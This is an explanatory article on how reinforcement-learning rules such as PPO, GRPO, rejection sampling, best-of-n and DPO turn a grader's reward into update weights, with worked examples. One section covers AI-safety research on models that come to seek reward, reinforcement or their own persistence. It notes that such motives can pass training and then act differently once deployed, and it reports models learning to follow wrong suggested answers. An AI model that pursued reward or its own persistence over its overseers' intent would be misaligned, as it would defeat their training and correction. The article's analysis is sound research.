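# Whether a higher reward always brings stronger reinforcement in AI training

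## Reward, reinforcement and what it means for one to rise with the other

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. A language model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text, for instance to teach the model to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems.

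The *reward* is the score a grader gives an answer. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or a second model that imitates human ratings. *Reinforcement* is how strongly the training step then pushes up the probability of that answer. In the simplest algorithm, the two are nearly the same. Most algorithms now in use first compare the reward with the rewards of other answers, rescale it, rank it, or discard some answers altogether. An answer with a higher reward may therefore get more reinforcement, the same amount, or in some cases less.

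The difference between reward and reinforcement matters to a dispute about what this kind of training produces. Some researchers expect models that aim for high reward. But reinforcement is what changes the model, so a model might come to aim for reinforcement instead. The more closely reinforcement follows reward, the more alike these two kinds of model would look.

### One training step

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. One question was (36 + 22) × 6, with the options A 356, B 344, C 359 and D 348. The model answered each question eight times, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The example below uses this arithmetic question with invented results.

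The model is a probability distribution over answers, so eight draws for one prompt can differ. Suppose it gives A, B, C and D a probability of one quarter each, and the draws are three Ds, two As, two Bs and a C. Each draw is a *sample*, and the eight together are a *group*. A sample's *siblings* are the other seven samples in its group. The grader gives every D a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0.

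Next the trainer turns each reward into an *update weight*. A common rule subtracts the group's average reward, here 3/8, which leaves each D with 0.625 and each wrong answer with −0.375. Researchers often call this number the sample's advantage. The parameters then change according to

θ ← θ + η (1/G) Σ wᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

Here θ is the list of the network's parameters, and the arrow means that the expression on the right replaces the old list. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the step size. G is the number of samples in the group, here eight, and Σ adds up one term per sample. In each term, yᵢ is the sample, x the prompt, wᵢ the update weight, and π(yᵢ|x) the probability the model gives that answer on that prompt. For an answer of many words, log π(yᵢ|x) is the sum of the log probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words), each given what came before.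 ∇ is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which log π(yᵢ|x) rises fastest.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert interprets each term as a direction multiplied by a number, the update weight. A positive weight moves the parameters in the direction that makes the answer more likely, a negative weight moves them the opposite way, and a sample with a weight of zero contributes nothing. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that this is almost the same update as in ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns to copy example answers. Here, though, the model wrote the examples itself, and each one has a weight.

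The arithmetic is short for a toy model whose only parameters are four numbers, one per letter. The model turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. The gradient of log π(D) with respect to each number is minus that letter's current probability, plus 1 for D. Because the eight update weights sum to zero, the subtracted probabilities cancel. D's number rises by η × (3 × 0.625)/8, or 0.234η. The numbers for A and B each fall by 0.094η, and C's falls by 0.047η. With η set to 1, the probability of D rises from 25% to 31.3%, while A and B drop to 22.5% and C to 23.6%. Real training takes far smaller steps and uses the same parameters for every prompt.

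An update weight and a change in probability are different quantities. A and C had the same update weight, but C lost less probability because the model drew it only once. Soubki and colleagues use "reinforcement" for the change in probability, measured as the ratio of an answer's probability after the step to its probability before. The update weight is easier to compare across algorithms because it depends only on the rewards and the rule, so "reinforcement" will mean the update weight unless stated otherwise.

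If the trainer uses the raw reward as the update weight, the average of r ∇log π(y|x) over all the answers the model might draw is the gradient of the model's expected reward, so each step moves, on average, towards higher expected reward. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the steps less noisy, and it leaves that average unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sample itself. The group average does depend on it slightly, because it includes the sample's own reward, so some trainers subtract the average of only the siblings, a method called leave-one-out. Lambert shows that this multiplies every update weight by G/(G − 1), which is 8/7 here, so each D gets 0.714 instead of 0.625. Williams called the reward minus its baseline "offset reinforcement", so the word "reinforcement" has been used for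 the adjusted number since the algorithm was introduced.

Other rules give other weights. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Davis and Recht prove that several popular algorithms each train the model to raise some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. They compare choosing among these functions to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, neither of which is best for every task. The result is reassuring because it shows that training as a whole favors correct answers when answers either pass or fail, but it doesn't show how one sample's reinforcement responds when graders can give many different scores.

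### Varying one sample's reward

We can test whether a sample's reinforcement rises with its reward by holding the rewards of the other samples in its group fixed, varying the sample's own reward r, and plotting its update weight as a curve, w(r).

Under the rule that subtracts the group average, with S for the sum of the siblings' rewards, the curve is

w(r) = r − (r + S)/8 = (7r − S)/8

Reinforcement rises linearly with reward. One more point of reward adds only 7/8 of a point of reinforcement, because it also raises the average that the trainer subtracts. Under leave-one-out, it adds exactly one point.

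The comparison is between two possible rewards for the same sample, not between two samples in the same group. For one of the Ds, two siblings are right, so S is 2 and w(1) is 0.625. If the grader had marked that D wrong, its update weight would have been w(0) = −0.25. This is higher than the −0.375 the actual wrong answers got, because marking the D wrong would have lowered the group average.

The distinction matters in a variant Davis and Recht mention, in which the trainer subtracts the group average and then divides by the group's variance, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Within any one group, a sample with a higher reward still gets a higher update weight, but raising a sample's reward can lower its own weight. Suppose the grader can give any score to the same D, with two siblings at 1 and five at 0. D's update weight rises from 2.67 at r = 1 to 3.00 at r = 2, then falls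 to 1.58 at r = 5 and 0.81 at r = 10. It falls because the outlying reward increases the variance faster than it increases the sample's lead over the average. Davis and Recht discuss the variant only for rewards of 0 and 1, where this problem cannot arise because a correct answer in a mixed group always has a positive weight and an incorrect one a negative weight.

A rule is *monotone in own reward* if raising a sample's reward, with the siblings fixed, never lowers its reinforcement. It is *strictly monotone* if raising the reward always raises the reinforcement. The curve w(r) can take five shapes that matter for the question:

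| Shape of w(r) | A simple example | What one more point of reward does | Monotone in own reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | r minus the siblings' average | Adds the same amount every time | Strictly |
| Rising but saturating | r/(1 + r), for r of 0 or more | Adds less and less | Strictly, unless the curve levels off completely |
| Step | 1 if r reaches a cutoff, otherwise 0 | Nothing, except at the cutoff | Yes, but not strictly |
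| Flat | 0 whatever r is | Nothing | Yes, but not strictly |
| Falling somewhere | r minus the group average, divided by the group variance | Can reduce reinforcement | No |

A step in the curve can occur at a fixed score, called a *threshold*, or at the score of a sibling, meaning another sample in the same group. The second kind of rule is a *comparator*, under which a sample has to beat its sibling but the margin makes no difference. One algorithm can also produce curves of different shapes in different groups, because the curve depends partly on the siblings' rewards.

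Pass/fail rewards give only two points on the curve, at 0 and 1. A line, a saturating curve and a step between them all match at those points, and so does the variance rule, which fails only further out. Their differences matter when the score has many levels, as when a grader adds the number of tests a program passes to a rating from a second model.

The test tracks only how one sample's update weight changes with its reward. Under the averaging rule, raising that reward by one point also lowers the update weight of each sibling by an eighth of a point. In practice, a model usually gets a higher reward by giving a different answer, which has its own gradient. The curve w(r) describes how the trainer converts reward into update weight, but it doesn't fully describe how training changes the model.

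### Where the question comes from

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that such language misleads. In Turner's account, reward shapes a policy (the model's way of choosing actions), but the policy need not pursue reward. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, the update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and these may involve trash but not reward. Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid its pleasant associations.

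In the arithmetic experiment, Soubki and colleagues added a line to each prompt in which another person suggested an answer. The grader rewarded only correctness, not agreement with the suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right at least half of the time, the models went on to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate set of test questions. This happened because a trait becomes more common when the answers that have it are, on the whole, the ones that gain probability. For a trait of the answer itself, such as agreement with a suggestion, the change in its average level over a training step equals its covariance with the probability ratio described above. The experiment used one small model with three runs per condition, so it is weak evidence of how strong such habits are in large models, but the covariance identity holds for any model.

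A model shaped by reinforcement might also end up aiming at reinforcement. Mallen and Shlegeris developed this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), where they proposed predicting a model's motives from what training selects. On their account, a pattern of computation inside the model gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. A *reward-seeker*, a model that chooses actions it expects to bring high reward on the current episode, does very well by this standard. In their simplified picture, reward is the only cause of selection, so whatever maximizes reward also maximizes selection.

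That step assumes that w(r) is linear. A footnote in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that the algorithm reinforces actions in proportion to reward, and that the extra complexity of standard implementations does not change the picture. But another footnote lists quirks of the algorithms among the influences that the simple picture leaves out, so the two researchers did not claim that it matches the algorithms perfectly.

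A month later, in January 2026, the AI safety organization Redwood Research published Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, which distinguishes a model that wants high reward on the episode from one that wants high reinforcement for each individual action. It distinguishes both from an *influence-seeker*, which wants its own way of behaving to persist by any means. Mallen measures the reinforcement of an action by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually counting for less. Language models typically get a single reward at the end of an episode. The return on every action then equals that reward, and Mallen concludes that the first two kinds of model would behave identically.

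But return is still calculated before the trainer normalizes, ranks or filters anything. A *reinforcement-seeker* in the full sense, a model that chooses actions it expects training to reinforce strongly, would care about the value after those steps. In Redwood Research's post, Mallen partly acknowledges this in a footnote about clipping, which limits how far one training step can move an action's probability. Mallen notes that past a certain point, higher return stops bringing more selection, and a model that cared only about return would give up too much in pursuit of extreme values. Mallen suggests that training might instead favor a model that cares about a bounded, rising function of return, which has the saturating shape.

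More recent definitions concern what the grader rewards rather than what training reinforces. In July 2026, OpenAI's alignment blog called a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. To adapt to the update weight instead, a model would also need a belief about what the training algorithm does with the score. Work on reinforcement has become more quantitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

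*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026) argues that it matters whether a model seeks reward or reinforcement, even if both aims do well in training. Motives that produce the same behavior in training can lead to very different outcomes once the model is in use. But training can only favor one aim over the other where they lead to different actions. Suppose w(r) always rises, so that more reward for a sample means more reinforcement whatever its siblings have earned. A reward-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker get the same prompt, know the same things about the grader and the training algorithm, and must choose an answer before seeing any scores. Does the same answer best serve both aims?

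## Group-normalized rewards: reinforcement rises, then levels off

The simplest training rules only subtract a baseline from the reward, so reinforcement rises with reward without limit. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Lambert describes as the basis of many early efforts to train on human feedback, gets its baseline from a critic, a separate network copied from the language model that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. The update weight is the reward minus this prediction. Because the prediction does not depend on the grader's score, each additional point of reward adds exactly one point of reinforcement.

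PPO usually spreads credit over an answer's tokens with a decay factor λ between 0 and 1, so each extra point of reward adds only λᵏ to the reinforcement of a token k places before the end. Reinforcement still rises linearly with reward, but more slowly for earlier tokens.

Leave-one-out and the group-average rule also produce straight lines, with slopes of 1 and (G − 1)/G respectively, and neither needs a critic. Practitioners call the group-average rule Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". The siblings' rewards shift these lines up or down but cannot change their slopes.

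A linear rule levels off only if someone limits the reward. If the trainer replaces every score above 5 with 5 before computing the update weights, reinforcement rises up to a score of 5 and then stays flat, so the rule is monotone in own reward but not strictly monotone. By contrast, if the grader itself never gives more than 1, there is no higher reward to earn, and reward and reinforcement stop rising at the same point. The documentation of NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, part of a training library, lists a function that maps rewards linearly from one range to another. This rescaling changes the slope of the curve, but flattens it only if the trainer also cuts off scores outside the range.

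### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) adds one more step. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 as a way to train without a critic, which saves memory. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, call it the standard method for bringing out reasoning in language models. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance:

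w = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The sample's own reward r affects both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so it isn't obvious that w rises with r. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation can make w fall as r rises, as in the earlier example with one outlying reward. To find out whether this can happen with the standard deviation, we can separate the sample from its siblings.

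Let m be the mean of the G − 1 siblings' rewards, and V their population variance, meaning the average squared distance from m. Let d = r − m be the sample's lead over its siblings, which is negative if it trails them. The sample pulls the group mean a distance d/G away from m, so

r − group mean = (G − 1)·d/G

For the variance, add up the squared distances from the group mean. The siblings contribute (G − 1)(V + d²/G²) and the sample itself contributes (G − 1)²d²/G². Adding these and dividing by G gives

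group variance = (G − 1)(G·V + d²)/G²

Taking the square root and dividing, most of the factors cancel:

w = √(G − 1) · d / √(G·V + d²)

The slope of this curve, meaning the reinforcement that a small increase in reward adds per point, is

√(G − 1) · G·V / (G·V + d²)^(3/2)

If the siblings' rewards differ at all, V is positive, so the slope is positive for every d and GRPO is strictly monotone in own reward. But w never reaches √(G − 1), because the square root in its formula is always larger than the size of d. The slope is greatest at d = 0 and shrinks as d moves away from zero. Each further point of reward therefore adds more than the one before when the reward is below the siblings' mean (the curve is convex), and less when it is above (the curve is concave). The concavity would matter to a model choosing between a safe answer and a gamble.

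In an example group of eight samples, four scored 0 and three scored 1. The table gives the eighth sample's update weight under three rules.

| Own reward | Leave-one-out | Group mean only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.43 | −0.38 | −0.77 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 9.57 | 8.38 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 99.57 | 87.13 | 2.65 |

Under GRPO, raising a sample's reward from 1 to 10 adds 1.62 to its update weight, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.03. GRPO divides the sample's lead over the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and an extreme reward increases both almost in proportion, so the weight barely changes.

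The curve levels off later when the siblings' scores are more spread out. The weight reaches 90% of its ceiling when the lead is about twice √(G·V), which is 1.40 here, so it gets there at a reward of 3.3. If the siblings' scores were ten times as spread out, the lead would have to be ten times as large. Doubling the number of samples from eight to sixteen raises the ceiling only from 2.65 to 3.87.

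The exact ceiling also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. Statisticians often divide the sum of squared distances by one less than the number of values, and PyTorch, the software underneath much of this training, does so by default. This shrinks every weight by the factor √((G − 1)/G) and lowers the ceiling to (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 for a group of eight, but doesn't change the shape of the curve. The open-source training library verl uses PyTorch's function in its standard GRPO code, while *PearlVLA* (2026), a method for systems that plan physical actions, divides by the number of values.

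### When the siblings tie

If all the siblings have the same reward, V is zero and the formula reduces to √(G − 1) times the sign of d. The curve becomes a step at the siblings' shared reward. Any reward above it gets the maximum weight and any reward below it gets the minimum, so in these groups the size of the difference doesn't affect the weight GRPO assigns.

In practice, trainers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which smooths the step slightly. With verl's default of one millionth and a group of eight, a lead of about three millionths of a point earns half the maximum weight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates the effect for models that recommend products or content. If seven answers tie and one scores a single grid step higher, that answer's weight is 2.47, the same as for a full success among seven failures. The rewards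 there come from the choices of a limited number of people, so a gap that small may depend only on which people the researchers happened to observe. For noise in general, *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards on a prompt.

With only two samples per prompt, each has one sibling, so V is always zero. Normalization then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. The paper's experiments leave out the division.

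When the scores of a sample's siblings differ only slightly, the curve of its reinforcement against its reward is nearly a step. Suppose seven siblings score between 0.49 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher reward still brings more reinforcement, but almost all of the increase comes within a few hundredths of a point of the siblings' mean. A sample that scores 0.6 gets nearly as much reinforcement as one that scores 1.

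### Pass/fail rewards

When the grader only passes or fails an answer, a sample has two possible update weights, and the gap between them is what passing is worth. The number of siblings that pass determines both. For GRPO with a group of eight:

| Siblings that pass | Weight if the sample passes | Weight if it fails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| 3 of 7 | 1.00 | −0.77 | 1.77 |
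| 7 of 7 | 0 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

A sample always gets more reinforcement for passing than for failing, and the gap is largest when the other seven samples in its group all get the same result. Without the division by the standard deviation, the gap would be 0.875 in every row. The zeros come from groups in which all eight samples get the same result, and some trainers drop these groups.

Davis and Recht describe a family of weighting rules that includes this one. Each rule gives the sample the weight b_s if it passes and a_s if it fails, where s is the number of siblings that pass. Both weights may depend on s in any way. In the table, b₃ is 1.00 and a₃ is −0.77. For pass/fail rewards, a rule in this family is monotone in own reward exactly when b_s is at least a_s for every s.

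Davis and Recht then ask what these weights do to the model on average. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. They prove that the average training step follows the gradient of some function h(p), whose slope is

h′(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) · C(G−1, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)^(G−1−s)

C(G−1, s) is the number of ways to choose which s siblings pass, and the factors after the gap b_s − a_s give the probability that exactly s of them pass. The slope of h is therefore the average gap between passing and failing. If no gap is negative, h never falls as p rises.

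h can increase even when some gaps are negative. Suppose that in groups of three, the gaps are 1, −0.5 and 1 when zero, one and two siblings pass. The slope of h is then 1 − 3p + 3p², which is positive for every p. Training would raise the success rate on average, even though a correct answer would get less reinforcement than a wrong one whenever exactly one sibling passed. An increasing h therefore doesn't establish that a higher reward always helps a sample, which can only be determined by checking the gaps themselves.

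GRPO passes that check because all of its gaps are positive. Davis and Recht find that its h is approximately proportional to the arcsine of √p when groups are large and the constant in the denominator is small. For rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, h is close to a logarithm. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, also derive the arcsine function for GRPO, by treating it as leave-one-out training on a transformed success rate.

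The function 2·arcsin(√p) has the slope 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the model succeeds half of the time and 4.6 when it succeeds 5% of the time, so one more percentage point of success would count 2.3 times as much on the harder prompt. Groups of eight fall well short of this limit. Their gaps all lie between 1.77 and 2.65, so the average gap must too. It is 2.47 at a success rate of 5% and 1.86 at 50%, a ratio of only 1.3. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that a group of eight achieves 54% of the arcsine gradient at a success rate of 5%, and that reaching 95% of that gradient would take 69 samples.

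### One prompt and many

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. If the training set had only one question, every increasing h would have the same best solution, because whatever raises p also raises h(p). Even with many questions, a sufficiently flexible model trained to the true optimum would answer all of them correctly under any increasing h. *ReAPO* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about its own training method, that dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of a prompt's average gradient but not its direction.

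Real models share parameters across prompts and don't reach the optimum, so an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. The function h determines how much the gain counts relative to the loss. Suppose an update would lower the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 40% and raise it on another from 5% to 14%. The average success rate drops, so the update would count as a loss when training on plain p. Under GRPO's h for groups of eight, the first change lowers h by 0.19 and the second raises it by 0.21, so the update counts as an improvement. Davis and Recht say the practical effect of such trade-offs is hard to guess when there are many questions.

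Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the total gradient comes from very easy and very hard problems in Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that GRPO gives the largest weights to prompts whose answers are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, such as those with a 7–1 split. Yu and colleagues find that prompts of medium difficulty dominate. Both are right, because the guide's claim is about individual weights, while Yu and colleagues add up the sizes of the weights over the group. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer gets a weight of 2.65, while each correct answer in an even split gets 1. Over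 the whole group, the sizes add up to 5.3 in the lopsided case and 8 in the even one. Without the division by the standard deviation, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so GRPO narrows the difference between the prompts but doesn't reverse it.

### Does the division discard useful information?

Leveling off protects training from a single extreme score, but large scores can be informative. In *GRPO's Main Flaw*, Cesista (2025) reports that GRPO did slightly worse than rules without normalization when a model had to complete several tasks at once. In one example, three samples score −1, one scores 0 and three score 1, and GRPO gives them weights of −1.08, 0 and 1.08. If the scores are −5, 0 and 5 instead, the weights are the same. Cesista argues that the wider spread shows that a model is consistently right or consistently wrong, and that training should respond to it more strongly.

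Multiplying every reward in a group by five does not strengthen the reinforcement of any answer, because reinforcement depends on how each answer's reward compares with the others in the group. Raising one answer's reward while the others stay the same can strengthen its reinforcement. A grader can therefore score a whole group generously without reinforcing any answer more strongly.

Some newer work supports Cesista for rewards with many levels. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 gets about the same weights as one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In a diagnostic run, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward with a fixed scaling factor than with GRPO's division. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon subtract only the mean when they train a model to search for information,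 because dividing would erase the size of the gap between rewards. With division, a lone success in a group of sixteen would get a weight of 3.75 however narrow its lead.

*GDPO* (2026) reports a drawback of removing the division by the standard deviation. Its experiments trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for correct formatting. Removing the division gave a higher correctness reward than standard GRPO, but the formatting reward didn't improve at all. So removing it can make training less stable when there are several rewards of different kinds.

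For pass/fail rewards, the choice seems to matter little. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found that removing the division neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened answer quality. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of the rule on a one-billion-parameter model and found average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%. That study used two runs per variant and only 80 training steps, too few to rule out differences that build up later. Still, these results are expected, because a linear rule and a saturating one differ mainly when scores have many levels.

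### Which rules trainers used in 2026

Dividing by the group's standard deviation was still the usual default in 2026. Both verl and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which draws eight samples per prompt by default, do this unless the user turns it off. Hugging Face warns that without the division, the size of an update depends directly on the scale of the raw rewards. inclusionAI's documentation, *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)*, describes separate settings for the mean and the standard deviation, so users can compute each over the group or the whole batch of prompts, or leave it out.

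Published recipes vary. ReAPO divides by the standard deviation in practice, although its theory uses raw rewards. Chang and colleagues train in stages and use the mean-only rule for the search stage. They also observe that developers seldom disclose enough detail for another team to reproduce their training, so an outsider often can't tell which curve applied when a particular model was trained.

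Even a linear rule may not stay linear in software. verl's PPO code subtracts the critic's prediction, then normalizes the results over the whole batch. If we simplify by giving each answer a single weight, the batch acts as one large group, and the GRPO formula applies with the batch size in place of G. For 1,024 answers the ceiling is about 32, so the curve is nearly straight over any ordinary range of rewards.

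Hugging Face also offers a mixed rule that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps more information about the size of a gap, because a narrow lead in one group no longer gets the maximum weight. But a higher reward can still lower a sample's update weight. Suppose a batch has two prompts with eight samples each. On the easy prompt, all eight samples score 1. On the hard prompt, seven score 0 and the eighth earns r. That eighth sample's update weight is 1.76 at r = 1, peaks at 3.74 at r = 8, and falls to 3.63 at r = 100.

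The decline happens because the sample's lead depends on its distance from the average of its siblings, which is 0, while the spread depends on its distance from the average of all fifteen other samples in the batch, which is 0.53. Once r is large, raising it further increases the second distance by a slightly larger percentage than the first, so the spread grows faster than the lead. In larger batches, the peak comes at a much higher reward. With 1,024 samples, half of the others passing and all of the siblings failing, it comes at a reward of about 500, far above what a pass/fail grader can give. Another of verl's rules subtracts each group's mean before measuring the spread over the batch, so for answers of equal length, reinforcement keeps rising with the reward.

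## Rejection sampling, best-of-n and preference pairs: only a cutoff or a comparison counts

Under the rules above, the size of a score affects the update weight, at least when the siblings' scores differ. Three other schemes use the score only to make a decision. Rejection sampling trains on every answer above a pass mark. Best-of-n trains only on the top answer in each group. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares two answers at a time, making the winner more likely and the loser less likely. In all three, changing a sample's score without changing a decision leaves its update weight the same.

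### Rejection sampling

Lambert describes rejection sampling as widely used but poorly documented, and lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the systems that used it. The trainer samples several answers to each prompt, grades them, throws away those below the pass mark and fine-tunes the model on the rest, as if people had written them as examples.

Plotted against a sample's own reward, the update weight is zero up to the pass mark, jumps there, and stays flat from then on. If the mark is 70 out of 100, a score of 69 earns nothing, and a score of 100 earns exactly what 70 does. Davis and Recht give the weight as

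w = R·M/(S + 1)

R is 1 if the sample passes and 0 if it fails, M is the number of samples in the group (G in the earlier formulas), and S is the number of other samples in the group that pass. The fraction appears because the trainer averages over the S + 1 passing samples, while the general update rule averages over all M. With eight samples, a lone success gets a weight of 8, each of four successes gets 2, and each of eight successes gets 1. The weights add up to 8 unless every sample fails, in which case the trainer skips the step.

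Failed answers have a weight of zero, but they still lose probability. In the arithmetic example from the first section, three of the eight draws were the correct answer D, so each D now gets a weight of 8/3. With the learning rate at 1, one step raises D's probability from 25% to 47.5% and lowers that of each other letter to 17.5%. A, B and C all fall by the same amount, however often the model drew them, because the trainer discards those draws.

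The gap between passing and failing is M/(S + 1), which is always positive, so by Davis and Recht's general theorem the average step raises an increasing function of the success probability p. The slope of that function simplifies to

h′(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p

The numerator is the chance that at least one of the M samples passes. When that chance is close to 1, the slope is close to 1/p, the slope of the logarithm. For a group of eight, the two slopes nearly match at a success rate of 50% (1.99 against 2.00) but are far apart at 5% (6.7 against 20), where most groups contain no success and the model learns nothing from them. At that success rate, getting within 5% of the logarithm's slope would take 59 samples. Even so, this method with a group of eight favors hard prompts much more than GRPO does. Its slope at 5% is 3.4 times its slope at 50%, compared with 1.3 times for GRPO. Davis and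 Recht note that a trainer can target the logarithm exactly by sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers, however long that takes.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same estimator from the logarithm. It expands the logarithm as an infinite series and proves that averaging over the successes in a group of N samples optimizes the first N terms. Taking more samples per prompt therefore changes the training objective, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. The practical version also subtracts 1 from every weight in a group with at least one success. In a group of eight, a lone success then gets a weight of 7 and each failure gets −1, while eight successes all get 0. Within a mixed group, a success still always gets a higher weight than a failure. On mathematical reasoning, this version needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO to get the same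 result when the model could make several attempts at a problem.

Trainers choose different divisors. Some pool the passing answers from all prompts into one dataset and weight them equally. The jump at the pass mark is then the same size however the other answers to the same prompt scored, and the average step follows plain p again, as in REINFORCE without a baseline.

### Best-of-n

A cutoff is hard to set when the grader is a second model whose scores have no natural zero. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *RAFT* by ranking the answers. Their trainer samples K answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then fine-tunes the model on these answers and repeats the cycle with the improved model. They point out that selecting by rank makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

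With best-of-n, the curve is again a step, but the best sibling's score now sets where the step falls. If the best of a sample's seven siblings scores 0.7, the sample gets a weight of zero for any score below 0.7 and the full weight of 8 for any score above it. If two samples tie at the top, the trainer can keep both or pick one of them arbitrarily.

When the grader only passes or fails answers and the trainer keeps all ties, the two schemes keep the same answers in every group that has a success. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the method this way on mathematics problems, with four answers per prompt. A seven-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%, about the same as with PPO (52.5%) and below GRPO (56.3%). Adding two corrections from PPO raised it to 56.1%. The corrected version learned faster than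 GRPO early on, but the variety of its answers shrank quickly and GRPO overtook it. The result suggests that using a cutoff loses little when rewards are pass/fail, but the experiment didn't test scores with many levels.

Lambert also describes a version that ranks answers across prompts. In a worked example with five prompts and four answers each, the trainer keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall. The third prompt contributes two answers, which score 0.9 and 0.7, while the best answer to the fifth prompt scores 0.6 and is dropped. The per-prompt rule would have kept that answer because it beat the 0.5 of another answer to the same prompt, but under the overall rule it has to beat the 0.7 from a different prompt.

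All of these steps assume that the siblings' rewards are fixed. A model that is still choosing its answer doesn't know them. Let F be the share of the model's answers to the prompt that score lower than a given answer. If exact ties are rare, the chance that all n − 1 siblings score lower is F^(n−1), so the expected update weight is

n · F^(n−1)

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a training signal of this form, proportional to the chance that every competing sample is worse. In a group of eight, an answer of median quality has an expected weight of 0.06, one at the 90th percentile 3.8, and one at the 99th percentile 7.5. About 83% of all reinforcement goes to the top fifth of answers. The weight is a step function when the competing answers are fixed, and it becomes a smooth curve when averaged over possible competitors, but it still depends only on rank. *BOND* (2024) shows that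 best-of-n in general depends only on the share of answers that a sample beats, so doubling every score above 0.9 would not change the weights.

### Direct preference optimization

In DPO, the trainer only needs to know which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The original method uses a fixed set of judged pairs. Later versions, which fit the question here, use new pairs of answers drawn from the current model.

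DPO measures how far training has already separated the two answers. Call the sample y and its sibling y′. The margin is

m = β [log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x))]

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β is a positive constant. The margin m is positive if training has made y more likely relative to y′. The function 1/(1 + e^(−m)) converts the margin into q, the model's implied probability that y beats y′. Rafailov and colleagues take this formula from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores.

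Differentiating DPO's loss gives the two possible update weights for the sample:

- if it wins, w = β(1 − q)
- if it loses, w = −βq

In DPO, the rejected response gets a weight equal in size to the chosen response's but opposite in sign. Reward affects these weights only by deciding which response is chosen and which is rejected. If the rejected response scores 5, the chosen one gets the same push whether it scores 6 or 10. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that DPO uses "which response is better" but not how much better. In the paper's framework, DPO treats every win as infinitely large, so no finite margin between the two responses fully meets its objective.

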